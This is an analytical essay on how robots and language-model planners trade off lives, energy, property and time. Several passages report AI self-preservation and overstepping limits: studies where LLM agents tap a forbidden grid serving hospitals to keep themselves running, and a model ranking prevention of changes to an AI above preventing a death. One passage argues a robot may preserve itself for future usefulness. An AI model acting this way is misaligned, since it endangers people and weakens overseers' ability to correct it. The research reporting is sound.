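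They tested the planner on three simulated tasks, with 100 trials in each of five versions of a task. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

| Planner | Underwater sampling | Warehouse delivery | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lexicographic planner, one context after another | 39.2% | 28.3% | 88.7% |
| Neural network with adjustable weights | 62.4% | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| New planner without cycle removal | 88.4% | 83% | 95.2% |
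| New planner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New planner, contexts learned from demonstrations | 97.2% | 96.4% | 62.8% |

For the last row, the software inferred each state's context from ten demonstrations by a simulated expert, comparing the expert's actions with those each context's policy would have taken. This removed every cycle, but in the taxi task the software assigned enough states to the wrong context that the robot often failed to arrive, and the results varied widely.

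Rustagi and colleagues also compared the planners by their lowest score on any objective, and the new planner did best. That measure rewards balance, so it does not directly show whether the robot put the right objective first in each context. They also had a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, collect and deliver an object in an indoor model of the warehouse. Over five trials, it reached the goal only with cycle removal, scoring 0.90 of the maximum for avoiding slippery tiles and 0.93 for keeping out of the workers' way.

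A robot can also go back and forth when its priorities stay the same. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes a robot that simulated the results of its possible actions and headed off a second robot, which stood in for a person, before it reached a virtual hole. It succeeded every time with one stand-in. When two approached the hole, it saved one of them in 16 of 33 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 it had time to save at least one but saved neither, because it started towards one, then detected the other and changed course. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a later robot with a safeguard. Its software imposes the best option only if it scores at least 0.2 more than the next best.

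The stretcher problem remains after cycles are removed. A robot that leaves its stretcher behind still reaches its goal, so it passes the check in step 3. Step 1 favors such plans because the planner works out the policy for ordinary errands as if the same priorities applied in emergencies.

People also have to define the contexts and choose an order for each, although the software can learn where each context applies. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions are ethical as well as technical, and that they often rest on the subjective judgement of experts in the field. For example, a hospital would have to decide what counts as an emergency. If it sets the threshold at a 1% risk of death, the robot will use any amount of energy to help someone with a 1.1% risk, but will treat someone with a 0.9% risk under the order it uses for routine tasks such as fetching cups.

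### Reanimate now or recharge?

Energy can matter morally, although the discussion so far has treated it only as a cost. A robot that drains its battery may be unable to help the next person, which is presumably why the Andersons' eldercare robot has a duty to stay ready for work. Damage to a robot can also matter morally, because it can endanger people the robot is carrying. Scheutz mentions a military transport vehicle that will not go back behind enemy lines for missing soldiers because it already has wounded people on board.

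Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, use a case of this kind to argue that utilities are not enough. Their robot looks after up to three patients in separate rooms. A request may be for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation, and the robot knows only how likely each task is. The designers don't let patients state a request's actual priority, because patients might exaggerate to get faster service. At each request, the robot either answers or goes to recharge.

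Suppose the robot is with a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough power to resuscitate the patient but not to return to its charging station afterwards, and other patients will very probably need resuscitation later. If the expected number of later rescues is high enough, recharging has the higher expected utility, so the robot leaves the patient to die. Baum and colleagues say that at least some ethicists would reject this decision. They add that even people who accept it should not build such a robot, because nobody who saw it leave would trust it. They claim that one can construct such cases for any assignment of utilities, and conclude that the robot needs explicit constraints.

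This argument shows that no finite weight protects a patient who already needs help in every imaginable hospital, but not that utilities fail in this one. Suppose two other patients each have a 0.9 chance of needing reanimation later, and every attempt succeeds. If each rescue is worth 1,000, reanimating the first patient scores 1,000 and recharging scores 1,800, so the robot leaves to recharge. If the designer raises the value of rescuing a patient who already needs help to 2,000, the robot stays. Adding enough patients would make recharging score higher again, but this robot has only three. If each needs at most one reanimation, a weight of more than twice the value of a later rescue always keeps the robot with the present patient.

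The argument from trust is also weaker than it looks. Before anyone falls ill, the three patients don't know who will need help first. If the robot always stays, it saves one of them. If it recharges, it saves 1.8 on average, which raises each patient's chance of rescue from about 33% to 60%. Patients who understood this would have a reason to prefer the robot that recharges. Relatives who watched it leave might still be horrified, and their reaction could make people refuse its help, but Baum and colleagues report no study testing this. A designer could also include lost trust in the utility function, though the robot would then have less reason to stay when nobody was watching.

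A better reason to favour the present patient is that this patient certainly needs help and nobody else is there. The later emergencies are only forecast, and a nurse might deal with them. The later losses should therefore be estimated carefully, and a utility function can include these uncertainties.

Baum and colleagues propose a constraint that filters the robot's options before it compares their utilities. If a request has high priority, the only permitted option is to answer it. If it has low priority and answering it would leave the robot unable to get back to the charger, the only permitted option is to recharge. But since the robot doesn't know the priority, they replace the filter with a sum. Each principle has a relevance, and it supports an option with a strength equal to its relevance multiplied by the probability that it applies. For each option, the robot adds these strengths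 to the expected utility, then it picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose the rule about high-priority requests has a relevance of 100 and the rule about recharging has a relevance of 10. If a request has a 5% chance of being a reanimation and is otherwise trivial, the support for answering is 0.05 × 100 = 5 and the support for recharging is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If the expected utilities are equal, the robot recharges unless the chance of a reanimation is above about 9%. Baum and colleagues' solution therefore reintroduces the kind of weighing that the example was meant to rule out. They concede that, with this method, nobody can verify that the robot will always attempt a rescue when there is the smallest hope. They consider this acceptable in many settings and recommend stricter filters where the danger is greater.

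### Counting energy as lost future help

In the wounded-person case, carrying the person adds 0.15 to their chance of survival. Suppose that under cost assignment 2, carrying them leaves the battery too low for another rescue. There is a 0.2 chance that a second person will need the robot before it can recharge, and without the robot's help that person's chance of survival would fall by 0.6. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 of a life, which is less than 0.15, so the robot carries the first person. If the chance of a second emergency is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.18 and the robot waits, with the decision changing at a chance of 0.25.

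The value of a life doesn't affect this comparison, because there are lives on both sides, but the calculation does give the factor k. If a life is worth 1,000 units, losing 0.12 of a life lowers the score by 120, or about 0.2 for each of the 598 extra units of energy. This k is below the limit of 0.25 for carrying. Losing 0.18 of a life gives a k of about 0.3, which is above the limit.

So the designer can calculate k from what the energy may be needed for, instead of choosing it by how serious the present situation feels. Next to a charging station, k is close to zero whether the robot is fetching a cup or saving a life. At a remote site with one charge left, k may be high even in an emergency. The value of a life stays the same, so changing k in this way need not make plans inconsistent.

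A fixed penalty per unit of energy is only a rough guide, because the loss depends on how much charge remains. A robot with 5,000 units can use 600 and still be ready for the next rescue, but one with 650 may not be. An MDP that includes the battery level in the state accounts for this automatically, as it did for the can-collecting robot. The designer should then remove the separate energy penalty, except for the part that covers electricity and wear, or the robot will count the same loss twice.

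Ambulance services have a related problem, since every vehicle they send leaves part of the area with less cover. In *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016) tested their own rule against the usual one of sending the closest free ambulance. In the region they studied, their rule cut the share of late arrivals by 18% but raised the average response time by 37%, and they do not claim that it is better in practice. In a separate study of a large Dutch provider, Jagtenberg and other co-authors found that always sending the closest ambulance led to about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as the best possible plan made with knowledge of every future call. A second rule reduced this to about 1.9 times.

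These results suggest that looking ahead can help later patients considerably but leave present ones somewhat worse off. They don't support leaving a patient without help, because the dispatcher only chooses which ambulance to send. Similarly, the robot calls for help if it doesn't carry the wounded person, whereas Baum and colleagues' patient dies.

### How much should a robot sacrifice?

Scheutz notes that a self-driving car choosing between hitting a child and hitting a parked car need not take its own destruction into account, whereas a human driver would also try to limit harm to themselves. If a robot has no interests of its own, damage to it matters only because of how it affects people. Its owner loses property, and the people it would have helped lose that help.

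Vanderelst and Winfield built a robot that ignores damage to itself whenever a person is in danger. They tested it with two NAO humanoid robots, one standing in for the person. The other simulated each of its options and scored the person's safety from 0 to 1 by how far they would end up from a dangerous spot. If the score was 0.75 or less, only the person's safety counted. Above 0.75, the robot's own safety and its obedience to orders counted. In effect, the factor on damage is zero until the person is safe enough and then jumps to its full value.

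They ran four experiments:

- With nobody in danger and no orders, the robot avoided the dangerous spot, although its original goal was there.
- When the stand-in ordered it to go to that spot, it went.
- When the stand-in walked towards the danger, the robot blocked its path, although this brought the robot closer to the danger than the stand-in.
- When it had been ordered elsewhere, it first stopped the stand-in and then carried out the order.

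This matches the ranking of Asimov's laws, but the second experiment shows a weakness in that ranking. Anyone whose orders the robot accepts can send it to its destruction for no reason, and neither the owner's loss nor future patients' loss counts against the order. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the laws to demonstrate their architecture and do not defend them as ethics.

Written rules for robots differ on this. One generated rule that Sermanet and colleagues used lets a robot accept more risk for a greater good, either for humanity or for its "own existence", which gives the robot's survival a value in itself. A rule in *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on science fiction to improve robot behaviour, originally allowed some self-defence even if a human might be harmed, and tied it to the robot's continued ability to protect people. An automatic review flagged this as a loophole, and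 the amended rule puts human safety above the robot's existence and forbids self-defence that poses any risk to a human.

The amendment makes sense for a robot that defends itself by hurting someone, but it would be too strict as a general rule about sacrifice, because future usefulness can be a good reason for a robot to preserve itself. Suppose carrying the wounded person would gain 0.15 of a life but destroy the robot, which saves 0.01 of a life per month on average. If a replacement takes three months to arrive, destroying the robot loses only 0.03 of a life, so it should carry the person. If it is the only robot on an island and a replacement takes two years, the loss is 0.24 and it should wait. The decision changes when the replacement time reaches 15 months, whatever the robot's price.

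The appeal to future usefulness is easy to abuse because almost any robot could help someone one day. A designer can guard against this by counting only help that nobody else would provide and by basing the estimate on records of past emergencies.

Some evidence suggests that language models treat their own needs as reasons when nobody has told them how to weigh those needs. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of the same model into a simulated environment where each used one unit of power per turn and had to survive for 13 turns. The copies could draw on a shared battery or tap a grid. According to the prompt, the grid powered hospitals and homes, and using it was forbidden. Nearly half of the 11 models used the grid substantially more when power was scarce, while others, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, hardly ever used it. Some tapped it even when they had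 enough power to survive without it. The models are old and mostly small, and the hospitals existed only in the text. Still, in the models that used the grid more under scarcity, the exchange rate moved in the wrong direction, because harm to people counted for less as the agent's own need grew.

The owner's loss is harder to compare with a life, because the comparison requires putting a money value on risk. A human rescuer's duty to make sacrifices is limited to protect the rescuer's own life and health. A robot has neither, so it can be required to sacrifice more, but its owner bears the loss. A hospital that bought its robot to help patients has little reason to object if the robot wears itself out doing so. It is less clear that a disabled person's home robot should destroy itself to help a stranger slightly, since its owner may depend on it to get out of bed. Public compensation for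 robots lost in rescues would cover the financial loss, but the owner would still need a carer until the new robot arrived.

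## Where do the numbers come from, and who accepts them?

Counting energy as lost future help avoids putting a price on a life, because it compares lives with lives. But a robot that weighs a life against its owner's property or other people's time still needs a figure for their relative value. A weight can be computed to enforce a ranking, but somebody has to choose the ranking first. Principles learned from agreed cases depend on whoever judges the cases, and written constitutions depend on whoever edits the rules. Figures for relative value come mainly from designers, government economists, observed behaviour and language models.

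### Weights that designers choose

The simplest procedure is for engineers to pick weights and check that the resulting behaviour looks sensible. Researchers chose the vacuum-cleaning robot's weights of 1, 5, 200 and 40,000 this way. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) reports that the method's results matched the researchers' intuitions in every simulated domain they tried. That check covers only the situations they thought to simulate. It would not reveal, for example, that the same weights let the robot accept a 0.4% chance of injuring someone to avoid damage to itself.

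A reward function can easily imply trade-offs that its designers didn't intend. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) gave a simulated self-driving car 25 points for reaching its destination, −10 for hitting another vehicle, and −15 for either hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. Each of these events ends the trip, so a car that crashes or leaves the road also misses the 25 points for arriving. Hitting a pedestrian therefore scores 40 points lower than arriving safely, and hitting a vehicle scores 35 points lower, a difference of only about 14%. Leaving the road also scores 40 points lower, so these rewards give the car no reason to swerve onto an empty verge instead of hitting a pedestrian. A separate limit on the risk to road users does give it a reason. Designers can catch such mistakes by writing out the trade-offs their weights imply and asking whether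 they would accept each one.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments make a similar comparison when they decide whether a safer road junction is worth building. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay to reduce small risks of death, scaled up to one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The 2012 figure was $9.1 million, and the increase reflects changes in prices and real incomes.

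Economists derive the figure, which is not the price of any particular person's life, from choices in which people trade money for safety. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) mentions choosing a job and buying consumer products as private decisions in which safety matters. Suppose 100,000 workers each accept $142 less per year for a job in which the annual risk of death is lower by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer worker dies each year, and together they give up 100,000 × $142 = $14.2 million.

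In the wounded-person case, carrying the person raises their chance of survival by 0.15, which is worth 0.15 × $14.2 million = $2.13 million. The cost of the electricity depends on the size of a unit of energy. Suppose electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour and a unit is a whole kilowatt-hour, even though a mobile robot's battery could hold far less than 600 kilowatt-hours. Under cost assignment 2, the 598 extra units then cost about $120, and the gain in survival is worth nearly 18,000 times as much. The electricity would be worth more only if carrying raised the person's chance of survival by less than about 1 in 119,000.

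At these prices, a life is worth 71 million units of energy. If the energy cost stood only for the electricity bill, the engineer who valued a life at 1,000 units undervalued it by a factor of 71,000. The table shows what amounts of several other things would be worth the same as the gain in survival.

| Cost | Assumed price | Amount worth $2.13 million |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.20 per kilowatt-hour | 10.65 million kilowatt-hours |
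| People's waiting time | $30 per hour | 71,000 hours |
| Destroyed robots | $100,000 each | 21 robots |

The cost of electricity therefore never determines whether the robot should carry the person. If money were the only loss, any gain in survival above about 0.7% would justify even the certain destruction of a $100,000 robot. But the battery charge used can affect the decision if the robot cannot replace it before someone else needs help.

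Time can also matter when a rule affects many people. Suppose a lower speed limit for a hospital's robots would prevent 0.1 deaths a year but make patients and staff wait an extra 50,000 hours in total. At $30 an hour, the waiting costs $1.5 million, slightly more than the $1.42 million value of preventing those deaths. Transport officials already make this kind of comparison, and the US Department of Transportation publishes guidance on the value of travel time, including special values for walking and waiting.

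It is doubtful whether a figure derived from small risks holds for large ones. Someone who gives up $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death would not accept certain death for $14.2 million, and few people could pay $2.13 million to avoid a 15% risk. However, the hospital chooses the robot's rule before anyone knows who will be wounded. If each resident has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being the wounded person this year, the rule changes each resident's risk of death by only 1.5 in 100,000. This is about the size of the risks the figure comes from, and avoiding it is worth about $213 to each resident.

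A more serious difficulty is that willingness to pay depends on income. A designer who measured it separately in each district would produce robots that gave poor people's lives less weight. The Department of Transportation avoids this by using a single figure in its analyses, but that choice is a moral decision that does not follow from the data on wages and purchases.

Officials can also change the figure for reasons that have little to do with how people value safety. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission set the value for people under 18 at twice the adult value, up to about $26 million. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the commission withdrew this guidance effective 24 February 2026, partly because it increased the risk of litigation. A home robot that took its weights from the commission would have halved the weight it gave a child's life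 that day.

### Weights inferred from behaviour

Official figures cover deaths and injuries, but not whether a robot should interrupt a conversation. People have too many norms of this kind to program by hand, and the norms differ between cultures and change over time. Kasenberg's solution is to infer them from behaviour. Each candidate norm is a formula in temporal logic, with a violation cost that counts suspended steps, as for the vacuum-cleaning robot. The software looks for short formulas that also give a low value of

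violation cost of the observed behaviour − violation cost of random behaviour

Suppose a nurse enters a patient's room 20 times and fails to knock once, while someone acting at random would fail to knock 10 times. If we ignore the discount for later steps, the norm "knock before entering" scores 1 − 10 = −9. The norm "never walk through a wall" scores 0, because neither of them would violate it. Lower scores are better, so the software favors the knocking norm, which describes something specific about the nurse's behavior.

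Another of Kasenberg's algorithms infers the weights of a given set of norms. It computes the best policy under some set of weights, measures how far this policy differs from the observed one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. In the wounded-person case, suppose the robot has watched a human porter who carries people when this uses 300 extra units of energy but calls for help when this would use 598. If carrying always adds 0.15 to the chance of survival, the porter's choices imply that a life is worth between 2,000 and 3,987 units. If the porter had carried the person every time, the robot would have learned only a minimum value. And if two norms never conflict while the robot is watching, it can't learn which one matters more.

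In several simple simulated domains, the norm-inference algorithm found norms that explained the observed behaviour. But it produces a set of alternatives, and someone has to choose one. In 2018, Kasenberg still described learning several norms together with their weights as future work.

The typical error of this method is to mistake what people do for what they think is right. The porter may have called for help because of a bad back, in which case the inferred weight would reflect a problem the robot doesn't have. Observers can reduce such errors by asking people why they acted as they did, but must then decide which reasons should count.

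### Risk weights in automated driving

Every manoeuvre a car makes shifts small risks between its passengers and the people around it, so researchers in automated driving need weights to compare risks to different people, as well as lives with costs. In 2023, Geisslinger and colleagues published a planner that scores possible paths on several ethical measures. Li and Okhrin list these as total risk, protection of the worst-off, equal treatment, responsibility and a limit on personal risk, and say that the weights follow regional guidelines.

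Li and Okhrin's own system, EthicAR, borrows the earlier planner's formula for harm. The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, and harm rises from 0 towards 1 with the road user's effective collision speed. That speed depends on how heavy each party is:

effective speed for A = mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B) × relative speed

If a 1,600 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the effective speed is about 48 km/h for the pedestrian and 2 km/h for the car.

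The system then combines three measures into an ethical cost:

ethical cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average difference in risk between pairs of road users + w₃ × (worst harm)^γ

The worst harm counts regardless of how likely it is, and γ controls how strongly the cost responds to it.

The weight on equality, w₂, can make the car put one person in more danger without making anyone safer. Suppose one manoeuvre gives a cyclist a risk of 0.05 and the car's passenger a risk of 0.04, while another gives both of them 0.05, and the worst possible harm is the same. If w₁ and w₂ are both 1, the first manoeuvre has a cost of 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.055 and the second has a cost of 0.05 + 0 = 0.05. The car would choose the second, which raises the passenger's risk and leaves the cyclist's unchanged. With two people, this can happen whenever w₂ is more than half of w₁. To prevent it, the designer can discard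 any manoeuvre that is worse than another for someone and better for nobody.

During training, the ethical cost acts as a limit, and the algorithm looks for a policy that maximises

total reward − λ × (total ethical cost − limit)

It raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The final λ is an exchange rate between driving performance and risk to people. Nobody chose this rate directly, because it results from the limit, the traffic and the reward.

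Li and Okhrin trained and tested the car in a simulator with recorded traffic from six US cities. They report that it reduced ethical risk compared with baseline methods and maintained its driving performance. So the method can lower ethical risk as they defined it, but whether that definition is right depends on the weights. They chose to treat all road users equally in the ethical cost, and mention that a designer could give extra weight to pedestrians and cyclists instead.

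### Exchange rates in language models

When a language model plans for a robot, there may be no explicit weights at all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed a way to infer what exchange rates a model's choices imply. They described two states of the world, asked the model which it would prefer, and repeated this for many pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, with the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome x a utility with an average μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that this formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

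P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the probability is 50% if the averages are equal and approaches 100% as the gap grows.

To find exchange rates, they varied the number of lives saved, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose a is 1 for two countries and b is higher by 2.3 for one of them. Saving one person there then has the same utility as saving about ten in the other, since ln(10) is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues found roughly this rate for GPT-4o, with one Japanese life counting for ten American lives. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applies a similar method to later models. It puts GPT-4o's original rate between Nigerian and American lives at roughly 1 to 20.

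The shape of the curve would be alarming in a robot even if every country had the same values of a and b. With a logarithmic curve, saving ten people for certain is as good as a coin toss that saves either one person or a hundred, although the coin toss saves 50.5 people on average.

However, these figures may not predict what a robot would do. They come from asking the model which state of the world it would prefer, and the model could treat this as a choice between two pieces of news. But a planner at the scene of an accident has to decide whom to save, knowing that the other person may die as a result.

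*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether exchange rates depend on the task. Five models compared the same pairs of outcomes, either with no further context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For money against human life, it was 1.89 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the model most sensitive to context. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

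A shift of this size could reverse the robot's decision. Under cost assignment 2, the robot carries the wounded person if a life is worth more than 3,987 units. If one prompt produced a value of 3,000 and another a value 1.89 times as high, or 5,670, the robot would wait under the first prompt and carry the person under the second. Trhlik and colleagues did not test prompts for controlling robots, so a designer would have to measure the rates with the robot's own prompts. Their larger figures also need careful interpretation, because the researchers measure an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, which becomes huge when the denominator is close to zero.

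If a model has coherent values and prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a test if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the tests, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, passed 80.1%.

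This is a strict test, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. When the models compared the versions directly, they ranked them correctly 97.3% of the time. Results were also best on statements about life and species, which a rescue robot would need most. The average there was 68% for models without reasoning and 89% for models with it, and Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed every test. Mazeika and colleagues had found that preferences became more coherent as models grew, but Ajayi and colleagues did not. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3% of the tests and the larger GPT-5.4 only 58.6%.

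Stated preferences also do not necessarily affect other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) measured the preferences of seven models, then gave them writing tasks in a supposed competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Independent judges preferred the texts written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By contrast, telling the models how important it was to do well led to a win rate of 76.8%.

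So an alarming exchange rate is weak evidence that a model will work harder for some people than for others. It is more worrying in a robot that has to choose between two patients, because that choice resembles the forced choices in which the preferences appeared. The safest course is to have the language model only describe the situation and propose plans, and to have separate software compare the plans using weights that people have approved.

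### What people expect of robots

People may not want a robot to use the same weights as a human rescuer. For *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments in which a total of 316 participants judged how a human or a robot acted in a moral dilemma. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and they blamed it more if it did not. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for a human, but blamed humans more for making it than for doing nothing.

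This is a problem for weights inferred from behaviour. If people hold back in such dilemmas because others would blame them for acting, a robot that learned from them would also hold back, and people would blame it for doing so. But the participants were judging imagined robots from written descriptions, and their answers concern sacrificing a person, which is quite different from spending energy or damaging property. Their answers don't justify building robots that kill one person to save several.

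Expectations also differ between countries. Answers on the Moral Machine website, which asks whom a car should spare, fall into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) changes the question to whom a robot should help first, so that researchers can compare a language model's choices with the preferences of a particular culture instead of a universal standard.

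Agreement with the public is a questionable target because people's answers can reflect prejudice. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far each language model's preferences are from the human average on nine factors, including gender, social status and physical fitness. A model that matched that average perfectly would copy any preference people show for saving those of higher status.

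### Taboo trade-offs

Many people object to any weight that puts a price on a life. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for weighing a sacred value, such as a life, against an ordinary one, such as money, and "tragic trade-off" for weighing two sacred values against each other, as when two patients need the same organ. In his research, people condemned an official for thinking at length about a taboo trade-off, even if the official chose to save the life, but they respected long thought about a tragic one.

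A weighted sum makes a taboo trade-off explicit. If the robot values a life at 1,000 units, its honest explanation for waiting under cost assignment 2 is that saving the energy was worth more than raising the person's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. People would be outraged, and the official US figures suggest that they would be right. In this case the outrage is a sign that the weight is wrong, and raising the value of a life would remove the cause of the outrage.

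Some people would still object to any finite value, and their position is harder to defend. They probably drive cars and buy products without paying for every available safety feature, so their own choices imply a finite value. Refusing to compare lives with money can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a hospital spends $10 million on robot sensors that prevent 0.1 deaths a year, and rejects a $1 million training programme that would prevent 0.5. Funding the training instead would save 0.4 more lives a year and $9 million. The hospital valued lives inconsistently, and applying any single value between $2 million and $100 million per annual death prevented would have corrected this.

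But people who refuse to name a price may be showing commitment rather than failing to work out a value. A carer willing to discuss how much money a patient's life was worth would be hard to trust, even if the figure was high. A hospital can respect this by setting its rates in public, before anyone is hurt, and giving the robot a limit to follow at the bedside.

Designers may also be tempted to change how the robot describes a decision instead of changing the decision itself. People will accept "I kept the charge for another patient", which describes a tragic trade-off, more readily than "I saved energy". That explanation is good if the robot really estimated the chance of another emergency and the value of its help there, but false if the software only subtracted a fixed penalty for energy.

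### Who should set the weights?

If designers set the weights, the manufacturer decides. Its engineers understand best what the numbers do, but a passer-by whom the robot might injure is not the manufacturer's customer and has no say. Buyers do not represent the passer-by either. People tend to approve of self-driving cars that save as many lives as possible but prefer to own one that protects its passengers. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compared GPT-4o's answers with people's answers to questions about such cars and found that the model, unlike people, preferred the life-saving car both in principle and as a purchase.

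A public authority sets official values, and it can apply one rate to everyone and has to answer for it. This seems right for risks to the lives of third parties, because the people at risk can at least vote and object. Regional guidelines for automated driving are based on the same idea. The consumer-safety commission's reversal on children shows that such rates can change quickly, so robots that use them need updates and a record of which figure was in force.

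When a robot infers its weights from behaviour, whoever selects the people it observes has much of the authority over those weights, even though that authority seems to belong to the community observed. If a hospital recorded only its busiest night shift, when staff have little time to comfort patients, its robot would rarely stop to comfort anyone.

Nobody chose the rates implicit in a language model, so they have no authority. Mazeika and colleagues propose replacing a model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates on behalf of the public. In their experiment, this reduced the model's political bias, and the effect carried over to new scenarios. But the experiment simulated the citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data. If language models lack the conflict between what people approve of and what they would buy, a simulated assembly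 may agree on weights that a real one would dispute.

Some weights should come from the person affected rather than from the public. An owner can reasonably decide how much wear on the robot a clean floor is worth, and a patient should decide how much pain to accept for a slightly better chance of survival. Few patients could state that as a number, so a designer might ask a language model to convert their own words into one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested this kind of conversion. A model read a description of someone's preferences and gave every option a dollar value, but the values were inconsistent with each other. Even if they had been consistent, the model could still have misunderstood the person. A patient who is awake can choose between the actual treatments, and the robot then doesn't need a number for that decision.

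## What should the robot do when it lacks information or time?

So far, the robot in the wounded-person case has known every chance of survival, had settled weights and had unlimited time to calculate. A real robot may lack any of these. If it does not know how its actions will turn out, perhaps because it cannot tell how badly an unconscious patient is hurt, it can often look more closely. Observation cannot settle how much a moral principle should count, so the robot also needs a way to choose while people still disagree about the principles. If it is short of time, it needs a faster procedure, even if the answer is sometimes worse.

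### When is it worth checking first?

Suppose the 0.80 chance of survival from waiting is an average over two equally likely kinds of wound. Waiting gives a 0.65 chance if the wound is severe and 0.95 if it is mild. Carrying the person gives 0.95 either way. The table shows the scores under cost assignment 2 if a life is worth 3,000 units of energy.

| Wound | Wait | Carry | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
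| Severe | 1,948 | 2,250 | Carry |
| Mild | 2,848 | 2,250 | Wait |
| Unknown | 2,398 | 2,250 | Wait |

If the robot doesn't examine the wound, it waits, with an expected value of 2,398 units. If it could examine the wound with perfect accuracy, it would carry the person when the wound was severe and wait when it was mild, for an expected value of 0.5 × 2,250 + 0.5 × 2,848 = 2,549. The information is worth the difference, 151 units, which the robot values as much as a 0.05 increase in the person's chance of survival.

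Information has value in this sense only if it could change the decision. If a life is worth 1,000 units, carrying a severely wounded person scores 350 and waiting scores 648. The robot therefore waits whatever it finds, so the check has no value.

A check that is sometimes wrong is worth less. If it identifies either kind of wound correctly 80% of the time, its value falls from 151 units to 61. Below about 66% accuracy, it is worthless, because the robot would wait even after a report that the wound was severe.

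Checking the wound can also do harm. The person may lose blood while the robot checks, and the robot may have to move them to see the wound. Suppose the check lowers the chance of survival by the same amount whatever the robot does next. The robot should then check only if that amount, multiplied by the value of a life, is smaller than the value of the information.

| Value of a life | Value of a perfect check | Largest loss of survival worth accepting |
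|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 151 | 0.050 |
| 4,000 | 299 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 299 | 0.030 |
| 71 million | 299 | 0.000004 |

The value of the check stops rising at 299 units because a robot that values a life at more than 3,987 units would carry the person without checking. For that robot, the check's only benefit is to save 598 units in the half of cases where the wound is mild. A robot that used the official US value of a life, about 71 million units, should therefore pick the person up without checking first.

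That conclusion depends on carrying being safe. If what looks like a mild wound may instead be a spinal injury, and carrying someone with that injury gives only a 0.85 chance of survival, then carrying gives 0.90 on average. A robot that checks first can get 0.95 every time. The check now saves lives as well as energy, and even a robot that places a very high value on a life should accept a loss of up to 0.05 in the chance of survival to make it.

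A limit or a ranking gives a different answer in the original case. If the hospital requires a 0.9 chance of survival, a robot that doesn't check has to carry the person, since waiting gives only 0.80. A robot that checks can save energy when the wound is mild, and it would accept a delay that lowers the person's chance of survival from 0.95 to 0.90 to do so. A robot that ranks survival first would not accept any delay.

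The robot can reduce the harm by calling for help before it checks. The check then doesn't delay the ambulance. It delays only the trips on which the robot carries the person, which happen in half of the cases. If a life is worth 3,000 units, the largest acceptable loss on such a trip is about 0.10, twice the figure in the table.

### Stealing insulin

People disagree about how bad it is to break a rule in order to save someone, as they do about the weights themselves, and examining the wound won't settle the question. Kolker and colleagues built their planner for such disagreements and tested it on an older dilemma about theft. Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. A delivery will arrive in two hours.

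Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour that he waits. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 0.6 chance that both live, a 0.15 chance that only Hal dies, a 0.15 chance that only Carla dies and a 0.1 chance that both die. Each death counts as −10.

| Plan | Chance that Hal dies | Chance that Carla dies | Expected utility | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the delivery | 0.84 | 0 | −8.4 | 0 |
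| Steal at once | 0.25 | 0.25 | −5 | 1 |
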